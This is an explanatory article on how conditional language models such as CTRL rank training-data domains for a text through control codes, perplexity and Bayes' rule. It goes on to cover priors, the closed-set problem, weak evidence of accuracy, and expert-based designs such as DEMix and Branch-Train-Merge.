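# Attributing generated text to training-data domains, and why the attribution does not measure truth

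## Language models that are told where their text comes from

Domain attribution ranks a language model's training domains by how probable each one makes a given passage. A domain is a part of the training data defined by its source, such as Wikipedia or one forum on Reddit. The technique needs a model whose developers labelled every training text with its source. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the technique in *CTRL*, along with a model of this kind that they built at the software company Salesforce. They warned that small changes in a passage's wording can change the ranking, and that the ranking does not measure whether the passage is true.

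### Tokens, log-probability and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, given the words before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33 and "of" is very unlikely. To generate text, a program picks a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

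Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Punctuation is also split into tokens, so adding a full stop to a sentence changes its token sequence.

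The probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, follows from the chain rule of probability. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, and the model multiplies them together:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose x is the three-token text "Rent is due", and the model gives "Rent" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "is" 0.5 after "Rent", and "due" 0.2 after "Rent is" (these numbers are invented). Then p(x) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01.

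A page of text has hundreds of tokens, and the product of their probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, as *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains. The log-probability of "Rent is due" is −2.303 − 0.693 − 1.609 = −4.605. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

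A long text usually has a lower log-probability than a short one because it has more tokens. Perplexity removes this effect. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which for the example is exp(4.605 / 3), or about 4.64. Lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability per token. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each step. If a model gives each of three colours a probability of one third, its perplexity on any string of colours is exactly 3. If red has 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the perplexity of "red red red red blue" drops to 1.89.

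More context generally improves a language model's predictions. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities for three very simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962. Using one previous word reduced this to 170, and using two reduced it to 109. Perplexities can be compared fairly only between models with identical vocabularies, because dividing the text differently changes what each prediction has to cover.

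### Adding the source to the context

A text's source is also context, and it can matter a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin generated sentences from simple models of Shakespeare and of the *Wall Street Journal*. Both sets were recognisably English, but they shared no sentences and hardly any short phrases. A model of both collections would have to infer from each text's opening words which kind of continuation was likely. A label at the front gives the model that information before the first word.

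A model with such a label is a conditional language model. It gives the probability of a text x given a label c, written p(x|c), and the chain rule applies as before, with c added to the context of every token:

p(x|c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Even the first token now depends on the label. In CTRL, the label is a control code, a token placed before a training text to name its domain. Two of CTRL's codes are Legal, for a Reddit forum on legal advice, and Reviews, for Amazon product reviews. The table extends the invented example to these two codes.

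| | No code | Legal | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rent" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| "is" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "due" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the text | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −3.00 | −6.91 |
| Perplexity | 4.64 | 2.71 | 10 |

The text is the same in each column. The last two columns also use the same model and vocabulary, so the comparison between Legal and Reviews is fair.

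Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a conditional model the loss over a dataset D is

L(D) = − Σₖ Σᵢ log p(xᵢᵏ | x₁ᵏ, …, xᵢ₋₁ᵏ, cᵏ)

where k runs over the training texts, i runs over the tokens of each text, and cᵏ is the label of text k. (Keskar and colleagues print the formula without the sum over tokens, which looks like a slip.) Each text adds its own negative log-probability under its own label. If "Rent is due" came from the legal forum, it would add 3.00, and training would push that number down.

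The formula has no term for the same text under any other label, so training never directly penalises the model for giving a legal question a high probability under Reviews. Any gap between the two columns arises indirectly, because the probabilities under a label must sum to one and the training texts under Reviews are mostly about other things.

### What CTRL learned from

CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters and is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Keskar and colleagues trained it for about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips, and described it on release as the largest publicly available language model. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the largest models now have many trillions of parameters and are trained on trillions or tens of trillions of tokens.

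The 140 GB of training text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, a large body of news, posts from 45 Reddit forums, parliamentary and United Nations translations, question-and-answer pairs, and OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Hugging Face's *CTRL*, the documentation for a version of the model in a popular software library, gives the vocabulary size as 246,534 tokens, which Keskar and colleagues estimate is about four times the size of vocabularies in similar models. With such a large vocabulary, common words rarely had to be split into pieces.

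Keskar and colleagues treated the data as one long stream of tokens and cut it into sequences of 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another. Each sequence came from a single domain, and they added that domain's code as the first token. A novel from Project Gutenberg would yield many sequences, each starting with the code Books.

CTRL was also trained with finer codes, which, unlike the domain code, do not start every sequence. A finer code appears at its own place in the text, often where a document begins, so a sequence from the middle of a long web page might start with the domain code and contain no finer code. In the reviews, the finer code is a star rating. After Reviews and a rating of 5.0, CTRL produced praise for a hair product, and after a rating of 1.0 it produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. For OpenWebText, which has the domain code Links, the finer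 code is the page's web address, which some later models also use as a label.

A user can make up a web address that never existed. Keskar and colleagues invented some in the style of CNN's website, each with a date and a few words about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model produced an article about George W. Bush when the date was in 2007, Barack Obama when it was in 2014, and Donald Trump when it was in 2018. The 2007 article is a plausible imitation of a news report, but its date is in September and it describes Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

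The domain code has the broadest effect on the output. Given the prompt "A knife" and the code Reviews, CTRL continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 and a few lines about a husband who cuts up his own meat. With the same prompt and the code Horror, for a Reddit forum of scary stories, the continuation had a scream, sobbing and a spider with burning tears in its eyes. These samples were chosen for the paper, and one pair cannot show how reliably a code steers the text. Two random samples under a single code would also differ, but probably not in genre.

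The effect also appears between more similar domains. The model continued the prompt "My neighbor is" with a complaint about neighbours who had started acting like jerks when given the code for a relationships forum, and with an account of a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool when given the Legal code.

### Turning the model around

Every training sequence has exactly one domain code, so the codes divide the training data into sets that do not overlap. Star ratings could not do this for the whole dataset. They cover only the reviews, and any sequence with a rating already belongs to Reviews. (The published list of codes does have one oddity, which is that the forum r/childfree appears in it twice, under Alone and under Extract.)

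The domains are separated by source, not by wording. A Wikipedia paragraph that a Reddit user pastes into a post can therefore appear in two domains, once under each code.

The domains do not overlap, so each training sequence comes from exactly one of them. If the labels overlapped, say one for Wikipedia and another for anything in English, a text could belong to both, and ranking them would mean little. With separate domains, one can hold a text fixed, swap one code for another, and see which code gives the text the highest probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, turns those scores into probabilities for the domains.

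This also works for new text, which need not have come from any of the domains. The method then finds the domain that makes the text most likely. Keskar and colleagues released a script that does the comparison and lists the domains in order of perplexity. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the lowest perplexity was 21.2, under Legal. The codes for a personal finance forum and a forum on frugal living came next, at 24.6 and 27.9.

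### Four questions about a generated sentence

Hugging Face gives an example in which CTRL receives the code "Wikipedia" and the prompt "The llama is". The model continued, "a member of the family Bovidae", and added that the llama is native to the Andes of Peru. Llamas belong to the camel family, whereas Bovidae is the family of cattle, sheep and goats.

- **What kind of text does it resemble?** An encyclopedia entry, fairly clearly. A ranking of domains is an attempt at this question.
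- **What data produced it?** This asks which training texts made the model likely to generate the sentence, so that without them it would have been less likely. They might be articles about llamas, or articles about antelopes that happen to use the same formula.
- **What supports it?** A document supports the claim if it states or entails it. The document could be one that was never in the training data.
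- **Is it true?** The part about the Andes is. The part about Bovidae is false, and would stay false if a hundred documents stated it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The llama sentence reads like Wikipedia but is wrong about the animal's family. A blog post with the same mistake would support the claim even if the post was not in CTRL's training data and so played no part in producing the sentence.

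The questions are easy to confuse, and they are confused in Salesforce's own announcement of CTRL. *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* describes the ranking in one place as a test of which domain "best explains" a text, and in another as a prediction of which training data "most influenced" it. Comparing codes in a finished model can show that the Wikipedia code makes the llama sentence more probable than the Horror code does. Finding out whether Wikipedia's articles caused the model to generate that sentence would require knowing what the model would have generated if it had been trained without them.

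## How the model ranks domains for a given text

CTRL gives the probability of a text under each control code, p(x|c). Ranking the domains requires the domain posterior, p(c|x), which is the probability of each domain given the text.

### From p(x|c) to p(c|x)

There are two ways to write the probability that a domain c and a text x occur together. Starting from the domain gives p(c) × p(x|c), and starting from the text gives p(x) × p(c|x). The two products are equal, so dividing both by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

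p(c|x) = p(x|c) × p(c) / p(x)

The term p(c) is the prior, the probability of the domain before anyone has seen the text. The denominator p(x) is the probability of the text over all the domains together, which is the sum of p(x|c) × p(c) over every code. It is the same number for every domain, so it cannot affect their order. Keskar and colleagues therefore leave it out:

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) × p(c)

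where ∝ means "is proportional to". In practice the calculation goes like this:

1. Put one domain's code in front of the text and run the model on the result.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. The code is only context and has no score of its own.
3. Add the logarithm of that domain's prior.
4. Do the same for every other domain.
5. Take the exponential of each total and divide it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to one.
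6. Sort the domains from highest to lowest.

In the invented example from the previous section, "Rent is due" had a log-probability of −3.00 under Legal and −6.91 under Reviews. If these are the only two domains and each has a prior of 0.5, the totals are −3.69 and −7.60. Their exponentials are 0.025 and 0.0005, and the posteriors are 0.98 for Legal and 0.02 for Reviews.

The script that Keskar and colleagues released sorts the domains by perplexity alone, skipping the last few steps. The text has the same number of tokens whichever code precedes it, so the domain with the lowest perplexity also has the highest log-probability. It has the highest posterior too if the priors are equal, but with unequal priors, sorting by posterior can give a different order.

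*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), a later Salesforce paper that shares three authors with CTRL, describes this use of the model as a generative classifier. Such a classifier learns what the texts of each class look like, then finds which class makes a new text most probable. The more common kind, a discriminative classifier, learns to output the class directly.

Most of the computation goes into running the model once per domain. Each run is called a forward pass, and CTRL has around 50 codes, so one ranking takes around 50 passes. Because the text already exists, a single pass scores all of its tokens, whereas generating just 50 new tokens takes 50 passes in sequence. The passes for different codes are also independent, so a computer can run them in parallel. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative or Discriminative?* that this shortens the wait without reducing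 the total computation. They also tested a design that needs less computation because it puts the label after the text. The model then predicts the label in a single pass, but it estimates p(c|x) directly and no longer gives p(x|c).

### A worked example

One example that Keskar and colleagues published with the script is "I lost 10 lbs! Feeling great!" Its perplexity was lowest under Diet, the code for a forum on low-carbohydrate eating. Weight, the code for a general weight-loss forum, came second, and Fitness came third.

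Converting these perplexities into posteriors requires the text's token count, because a text's log-probability is minus the token count times the logarithm of its perplexity. The published output omits the token count, so the table assumes eight tokens, one for each word, number and exclamation mark. It also assumes that these three domains are the only ones and have equal priors.

| | Diet | Weight | Fitness |
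|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 28.96 | 29.22 | 36.16 |
| Log-probability | −26.93 | −27.00 | −28.70 |
| Probability relative to Diet | 1 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Posterior | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The token count matters little here if it is nearly right. With seven or nine tokens, Diet's posterior would change by about 0.01.

The restriction to three domains matters much more. The script's list is sorted, so the roughly 47 other domains each had a perplexity of at least 36.16, but each still receives some of the probability. If all of them were just behind Fitness, Diet's posterior would fall to about 0.10. For the full list, Diet's posterior is therefore between 0.10 and 0.48, and Diet ranks first throughout that range.

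Length has a large effect on the posterior even when the perplexities stay the same. The perplexities under Diet and Weight differ by less than 1%, which makes the eight-token text only 1.08 times as probable under Diet. Over 256 tokens, the same difference per token would make a text about ten times as probable under Diet. That ratio is correct if the model's probabilities are correct. But if the model had learned one forum's style slightly less well than the other's, it would give each token a slightly lower probability under that forum, and over a long text these differences could add up to a confident posterior for the wrong forum.

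Krause and colleagues reduce the effect of length by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens and multiplying the result by a scale factor, which their model learns in training. They report that dividing by length made generation more robust for texts of varying lengths. With a scale factor of 1, the posteriors in the example become 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. The order is unchanged, but Fitness now looks like a serious candidate. A posterior of 0.48 therefore depends on the formula as well as the text, and two programs can compute quite different posteriors from identical perplexities.

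### The choice of prior

For p(c), Keskar and colleagues used a uniform prior, which gives every domain the same starting probability. They had also tried the empirical prior, which is each domain's share of the training data, but found that it weighted large domains too heavily.

The choice of prior can reverse a ranking. Suppose the fitness forum had contributed ten times as much text as each of the other two forums (an invented figure). The empirical prior would multiply its relative probability of 0.17 by ten, giving 1.69 against 1 for Diet and 0.93 for Weight. Fitness would move from last place to first, with a posterior of 0.47, and Diet would drop to 0.28. Weight would overtake Diet if its forum had only 8% more text than Diet's.

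The prior counts once, but the evidence from the text grows with every token. A tenfold difference in size is 2.30 on the logarithmic scale. With an average gap of 0.22 per token between Diet and Fitness, a text would need 11 tokens to overcome that prior. The gap between Diet and Weight is only 0.009 per token, so the text would need 255 tokens, nearly the full length of the sequences Keskar and colleagues used to train that version of the model.

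This probably explains why the empirical prior worked badly in the paper. The paper's examples are mostly single sentences, and its domains range from a large web collection to small forums. If the web collection were a thousand times the size of a forum, a sentence would have to be more than a thousand times as probable under the forum's code as under the web collection's for the forum to rank above it.

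The empirical prior is right for a text drawn at random from CTRL's training data, since such a text is more likely to come from a large domain. The uniform prior is right when someone first picks a domain at random and then picks a text from it. Neither case applies to a user who types in their own sentence.

The uniform prior also depends on how the developers divided the data. CTRL has one code for r/jokes and another for r/joke, so jokes start with twice the probability of all of English Wikipedia. Dividing a subject among several codes also splits its posterior. In the worked example, the two weight-loss forums have 0.92 between them, but neither has more than half. It is much clearer that the sentence resembles a weight-loss post than which forum it resembles more.

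Other work on generative classifiers has used both kinds of prior. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) assumes a uniform prior, which drops out of the comparison. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019) bases the prior on how often each label occurs in the training data. This is sensible when each label will occur about as often in the new texts as in the training data.

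Krause and colleagues used a classifier to steer another language model away from toxic text, but some of the outputs stopped mid-sentence. They thought this was probably because the classifier could not assign a high probability to a text being harmless until the text had ended, which favoured ending early. They fixed this by manually setting a prior equivalent to a probability of about 0.88 that the text was harmless.

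### There is always a winner

The posteriors must sum to one over the listed domains even if the text comes from none of them, which is called the closed-set problem.

CTRL's list has some large gaps. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a paper on steering generated text towards chosen topics, matched five of seven topics to CTRL codes but found none for Military or Space. Given a paragraph about rocket engines, the ranking would still put some domain first, perhaps Science or Technologies.

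The top-ranked domain can have a high posterior even when it fits the text poorly. Suppose a ten-token text has a perplexity of 500 under Science and 1,000 under each of 49 other codes. All of these are very poor fits, but the text is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable under Science as under any other code, so with equal priors Science gets a posterior of 0.95. The posterior measures how well a domain fits the text relative to the other domains, so a user who sees only the posterior cannot tell that all of them fit poorly.

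The perplexities contain some of the missing information. The table shows the five examples that Keskar and colleagues published with the script. The margin is the difference between a text's log-probabilities under its two best-scoring domains. It depends on the number of tokens, which is again an assumption. The fourth text is a 24-word sentence that begins "Anarchism is an anti-authoritarian political philosophy".

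| Text | Lowest perplexity | Second lowest | Assumed tokens | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love God" | Christianity, 55.7 | Atheism, 116.8 | 3 | 2.22 |
| "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" | Legal, 21.2 | Finance, 24.6 | 8 | 1.19 |
| "And then I saw him, the man in the mirror." | Horror, 17.9 | Scary, 18.6 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Definition of anarchism | Wikipedia, 34.45 | News, 34.48 | 30 | 0.03 |
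| "I lost 10 lbs! Feeling great!" | Diet, 28.96 | Weight, 29.22 | 8 | 0.07 |

"I love God" has the clearest top domain. With equal priors over its three best domains, Christianity's posterior is 0.85. But the text's perplexity under Christianity is nearly twice that of the weight-loss text under Diet, and Diet's posterior is only 0.48. The perplexity of "I love God" is high partly because the text is so short, and the first words of any text are hard to predict. Still, the comparison shows that a domain can lead by a large margin even when the text has high perplexity under it.

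The definition of anarchism is ten times as long, but its top two domains are almost tied. Over the three best domains, Wikipedia has a posterior of 0.42 and News has 0.41, even though the text reads like the opening of an encyclopedia article. A list that showed only the order would put Wikipedia above News and Christianity above Atheism, without showing that the second result is far more secure than the first.

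Concluding that a text came from none of the candidate domains requires a test that each domain can fail independently of the others. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives such a test for a related problem, deciding whether a particular language model generated a text. At each step, the entropy of the model's probabilities is how surprising the next token should be on average. If the model generated the text, the actual surprise over many tokens should be close to this expected surprise. The method attributes the text to the model only if the difference is below a threshold.

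One could try the same test on CTRL's winning domain, and answer "none of these" if the text was much more surprising than expected under that code. But the test becomes reliable only as the text gets longer, and most of the published examples have a dozen words or fewer. It also assumes that the model generated the text, whereas people wrote the prompts in CTRL's examples. For human writing, one could probably set a better threshold from real posts by measuring how surprising new text from each domain usually is under the model.

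### How accurate is the ranking?

Keskar and colleagues' evidence for the ranking is a list of nine prompts with the top three domains for each. Four of the prompts are variations on a sentence about global warming. They give no accuracy figure. They say they used the 256-token version of the model because it "provided better estimation of source", but they do not report how they judged this.

Most of the nine results look reasonable, but nobody can check them properly because most of the prompts have no known source. The model ranks r/babybumps, a forum for pregnant women, first and ahead of r/childfree for the prompt "I just want to be a fun aunt. I'm not interested in babies." It ranks r/fitness first and r/keto, the low-carbohydrate forum, third for "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean." These rankings might be errors, or they might be right about the vocabulary of each forum,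 if people there talk about babies or getting lean all the time. The prompt that comes closest to having a known source is the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet, which the model attributes to Project Gutenberg.

A better test would be to generate a text under a chosen code, remove the code, and check whether the model ranks that code's domain first. Repeating this many times for every code would give an accuracy to compare with the 2% expected from guessing among 50 domains. It would also show which domains the model confuses and how long a text must be for the ranking to be reliable.

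Before the test, one would have to remove any words in CTRL's output that reveal its source. The published sample for the running forum includes "Thanks r/running!", and samples under Reviews contain lines such as "Rating: 4.0". The method of choosing tokens also matters. Keskar and colleagues recommend one that nearly always takes the most probable next token, and text generated this way is likely to be unusually typical of its code, which would make the code easier to recover.

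Even a good score would only show that the model can identify the domain of text it generated itself. A second version of the test would use real text. Salesforce did not release the training data, but posts written in the same forums since 2019 would work, because CTRL cannot have been trained on them. The model might do well on its own text and badly on these posts if its imitations exaggerate a forum's typical features.

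Nobody appears to have published either version of this recovery test for CTRL. *Plug and Play Language Models* used CTRL as a point of comparison, generating 20 texts for each of the five matching topics, plus 15 positive and 15 negative reviews. Ranking the domains for those 130 texts would have completed a small recovery test, but the comparison had a different purpose.

Krause and colleagues came closer to a recovery test, using smaller models of the same kind. In one experiment, the model received a sentence and a code, either "contradiction" or "entailment", and had to write a second sentence that contradicted the first or followed from it. People then judged the relation between the sentences in 300 of the results, and their judgement matched the code 75.3% of the time. The readers did the job that CTRL's ranking would do in a recovery test, so the result does not measure the ranking,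 but it does show that a generated text may fail to reflect its code. A poor recovery score could therefore mean either that the ranking had failed or that the generated text had never resembled its domain.

The same paper has more direct evidence about how well such models classify. Krause and colleagues added the penalty that CTRL's training lacks, for a high probability under a wrong code. Their loss is

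L = λ × L₁ + (1 − λ) × L₂

where L₁ is the ordinary loss per token, L₂ is −log p(c|x) for the correct code, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 1 the training is like CTRL's. Lower values improved classification on all three of their tasks, although the models became somewhat worse at predicting text. In the experiment with human readers, the match between text and code rose to 81.8% with λ = 0.75. CTRL had no such term, so its ranking is probably less accurate than the same network could have achieved.

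Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) also tested generative classifiers on real texts with known labels in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They used almost exactly CTRL's procedure, putting a class token at the start, running the model once per class, and choosing the class with the lowest loss. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the generative classifier was right 79.8% of the time, against 90.6% for a standard discriminative classifier. It did better on the group of comments where each method was least accurate, with 61.4% against 53.3%. They attribute this to the generative classifier having to account for the whole text, whereas a discriminative one can rely on a few telltale features.

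That task has only two labels. CTRL has to choose among about 50, some of them nearly the same, so its accuracy on single sentences could well be lower.

Kasa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on nine datasets. Their largest generative classifiers beat the discriminative one when there were few labelled examples, but the advantage shrank with more examples. With the full datasets, the version that works like CTRL did worse than the discriminative classifier. They trained small models from scratch, with at most 12 layers against CTRL's 48, so the results may not apply to CTRL. But CTRL was trained on 140 GB of labelled text, which is presumably enough for a discriminative classifier to do better on most of its domains.

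They also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.48, 48% are correct. On a set of film reviews with five grades, the discriminative classifier was well calibrated regardless of the amount of training data. Making the models larger did not improve calibration and sometimes made it worse. Nobody has checked whether CTRL's posteriors are calibrated, so the 0.48 for Diet follows correctly from Bayes' rule but may not match how often such attributions are correct.

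Older work on identifying authors suggests that attribution depends heavily on the length of the text. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) used a separate model for each of 16 candidates, rather than a code for each, and chose among them by perplexity. The test texts ranged from 1 to 20 sentences. A recovery test for CTRL could vary the length in the same way.

The approach can be very accurate with much longer texts. *Artificial Sequences and Complexity Measures* reports an experiment that compared literary works with others by known authors and attributed each work to the author with the lowest cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. The attribution was correct in 86 of 87 trials. But repeated trials in the same study attributed *L'Asino*, a poem Machiavelli wrote in Dante's verse form, to Dante.

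## Other ways to tie a model's text to domains

CTRL distinguishes domains only by the token at the front of the text. Every domain uses the same 1.63 billion parameters, so deleting the code Reviews would leave the model with everything it had learned from Amazon's reviews. Some later designs tie a domain to the model more closely by giving it parameters of its own. Others keep the label but replace the fixed list of codes with web addresses. Their developers also define domains differently. A domain can be a source, such as a forum, a topic, such as medicine, or a cluster, which is a set of documents that a program has grouped because they use similar words.

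### One expert for each source

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and feedforward layers process each position separately. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, replaced every feedforward layer with eight parallel versions, called experts, one for each domain. During training, a medical paper passes only through the medical experts, so it changes only those experts and the parts all domains share, such as the attention layers.

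The DEMix model defines a domain by the source of the text. Its eight domains are newswire sentences, news articles, web pages, computer science papers, medical papers, US court opinions, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. CTRL divides text much more finely, with a separate code for each of 45 Reddit forums. Gururangan and colleagues say that the definition of a domain is still debated, and that they chose the source because it is easy to identify and conveys a lot about a document's language.

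New text often has no label, so DEMix combines the predictions of all eight experts:

p(next token | text so far) = Σⱼ p(next token | text so far, domain j) × p(domain j | text so far)

The last factor is the domain posterior, which DEMix computes by Bayes' rule, as CTRL does. DEMix uses the posterior to weight each domain's prediction of the next token, whereas CTRL presents it to the user as a result. In the earlier invented example, "Rent is due", the words "Rent is" have a probability of 0.1 under Legal and 0.005 under Reviews, so with equal priors Legal gets a weight of 0.95 and Reviews gets 0.05. The probability that "due" comes next is 0.5 under Legal and 0.2 under Reviews, so the weighted average is 0.49.

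Gururangan and colleagues tried the uniform prior, an updating prior and a cached prior. The updating prior is a moving average of the posteriors for the preceding blocks of text. Each block has 0.3 times the weight of the block after it, so the last two blocks have about 91% of the total weight. They computed the cached prior from a separate sample of 102,400 tokens of the same kind as the test text and kept it fixed during the test.

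The table gives the average perplexity on eight sources that DEMix was not trained on, including tweets, computer code and commercial contracts. The model sizes count the shared layers and one expert.

| | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DEMix, best single expert | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, equal weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| DEMix, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| DEMix, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
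| DEMix, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary model, no label | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary model, best label | 24.8 | 18.0 |

Replacing the uniform prior with the updating one gives the larger model a large improvement, about as much as replacing equal weights with Bayes' rule did. But the updating prior assumes that a text comes from the same source as the text just before it, and a single sentence like those in CTRL's examples has nothing before it. The improvement also may not generalize. *HDEE* (Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade, 2025) tried several priors, including the cached one, on an ensemble of three much smaller experts and got its best results with the uniform prior.

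The last row of the table is CTRL's design. Gururangan and colleagues trained an ordinary model with a domain token at the front of the text, tried all eight tokens on each unseen source, and kept the lowest perplexity. In the larger model, this perplexity was on average higher than that of a model without domain labels. This result quantifies the closed-set problem, in which one of the eight labels always ranks first even if none of them helps predict the text.

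On sources the models were trained on, the correct label lowered average perplexity only slightly, from 19.9 to 19.2 in the smallest model and from 13.6 to 13.4 in the largest. The label probably adds less in a larger model because the model can infer more about the source from the text itself. CTRL is slightly larger than the largest model in this comparison. A wrong label could still raise perplexity much more than the correct label lowers it, and a ranking depends on the difference between correct and wrong labels.

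DEMix also has a result close to the recovery test that CTRL lacks. Gururangan and colleagues computed the posteriors for held-out text from each of the eight training sources, and the correct source came first every time. For Reddit comments, the posterior was about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news. The test was easy because it used 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each source and only eight candidates. It is weak evidence of how well the method would rank 50 candidates for a single sentence.

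### A separate model for each source

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) gave each domain its own complete language model. They trained a seed model on mixed text, then copied it for each domain and continued training each copy on that domain alone. To predict a token, they averaged the copies' predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its domain. Ranking the domains therefore means comparing separate models, as in the older work on identifying authors.

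To check whether the division by source mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data divided at random. The average perplexity on the training domains rose from 17.2 to 23.0 at the smallest model size. The sources therefore differ in ways that help prediction, and the improvement does not come just from having more models.

Their largest collection has 64 domains. The table shows the three highest posteriors for some sources outside it.

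| Unseen text | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Covid | Twitter, 0.48 | News from 2021, 0.29 | Hacker News, 0.05 |
| TeX, a typesetting language | Stack Exchange, 0.64 | Markdown, 0.22 | HTML, 0.05 |
| Film reviews from IMDB | Film and TV reviews, 0.66 | Book reviews, 0.11 | News articles, 0.05 |
| Legal contracts | General web pages, 0.30 | Court cases, 0.21 | Supreme Court opinions, 0.14 |
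| Bills in Congress | Supreme Court opinions, 0.21 | General web pages, 0.13 | Stack Exchange, 0.11 |

Each of the 64 domains is a source of text, but the posteriors also reflect other properties, such as form and subject. The Covid tweets resemble Twitter in form and the news of 2021 in subject. TeX ranks highest under Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, probably because people who post mathematics there write it in TeX. Contracts rank higher under general web pages than under either collection of court documents, and DEMix also assigned them mainly to web pages. DEMix's Legal domain contains only court opinions, though a user who saw only its name might expect it to include contracts.

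### Clusters in place of sources

Many collections of web text do not record where each document came from. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore used clusters instead of sources. They represented each document by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and reduced the result to a list of 100 numbers. They then grouped documents with similar lists, keeping the groups about equal in size, and trained a separate language model on each group.

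The same lists of numbers determine the weights for a new text. If dⱼ is the distance between the text and the centre of cluster j, the weight of that cluster is

p(domain j | text so far) ∝ exp(−dⱼ² / T)

The program can also set all but the few highest weights to zero. T is a constant, which Gururangan and colleagues usually set to 0.1. If the squared distances to two clusters are 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 with T = 0.1, but 0.55 and 0.45 with T = 1. The weights add up to one, like a posterior, but they depend only on the text's vocabulary, and no language model has scored the text. The ranking therefore takes very little compute, but it would be the same whatever the language models had learned.

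Clusters only partly match subject labels. Gururangan and colleagues divided academic papers into 32 clusters and compared the clusters with the papers' fields of study. Political science and environmental science fell mostly into their own clusters, while computer science and physics were spread over several. In another experiment, models trained on clusters predicted text slightly better than models trained on labelled domains. Gururangan and colleagues note that labels are easier to interpret and can pick out domains that differ in more than vocabulary.

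Clusters that are hard to interpret are a bigger problem for attribution than for prediction. One cluster of web documents had "just", "like" and "love" among its most typical words, so a reader who knows that a sentence belongs to it learns very little about where the sentence might have come from. The number of clusters is also a choice, and a different number would put the same sentence in a different domain. The paper tried up to 128 clusters and found that 16 worked best with 168 billion tokens of training text.

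### What happens when a domain is removed

If a domain has its own parameters, they can be switched off after training. Gururangan and colleagues tested this in DEMix, where each domain's parameters are called an expert, and compared it with leaving the domain out of training. At the smallest model size, the average perplexity on a domain was 18.2 with all experts active, 28.5 with that domain's expert disabled, and 30.6 when the model was retrained without the domain. Disabling the expert therefore produced 83% of the increase in perplexity that came from leaving the domain out of training.

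The match was less close for individual domains. For Amazon reviews, perplexity rose from 20.5 to 39.0 when the expert was disabled and to 43.0 when the model was retrained without the data. But for web pages and news articles, disabling the expert raised perplexity more than leaving out the data did. The retrained model had a small advantage, because it was trained on Project Gutenberg's books in place of the missing domain and so still had eight experts. Disabling an expert also does not completely remove a domain's influence from DEMix, because the attention layers were trained on every domain.

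The models in Branch-Train-Merge share no layers, but they all start as copies of one seed model. Removing a domain's model raised perplexity on that domain by an average of 9.4 when the seed had been trained on all eight domains, and by 13.6 when it had been trained only on JavaScript code. Li and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that the collection forgets a domain to domains that were not in the seed corpus.

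In the collection of 64 models, the seed model was trained on the first eight domains, and each later batch started from an average of earlier models. Removing the Reddit model would therefore leave traces of Reddit in all the others. Only the domains in the final batch affected no other model, and even those may share documents with another domain.

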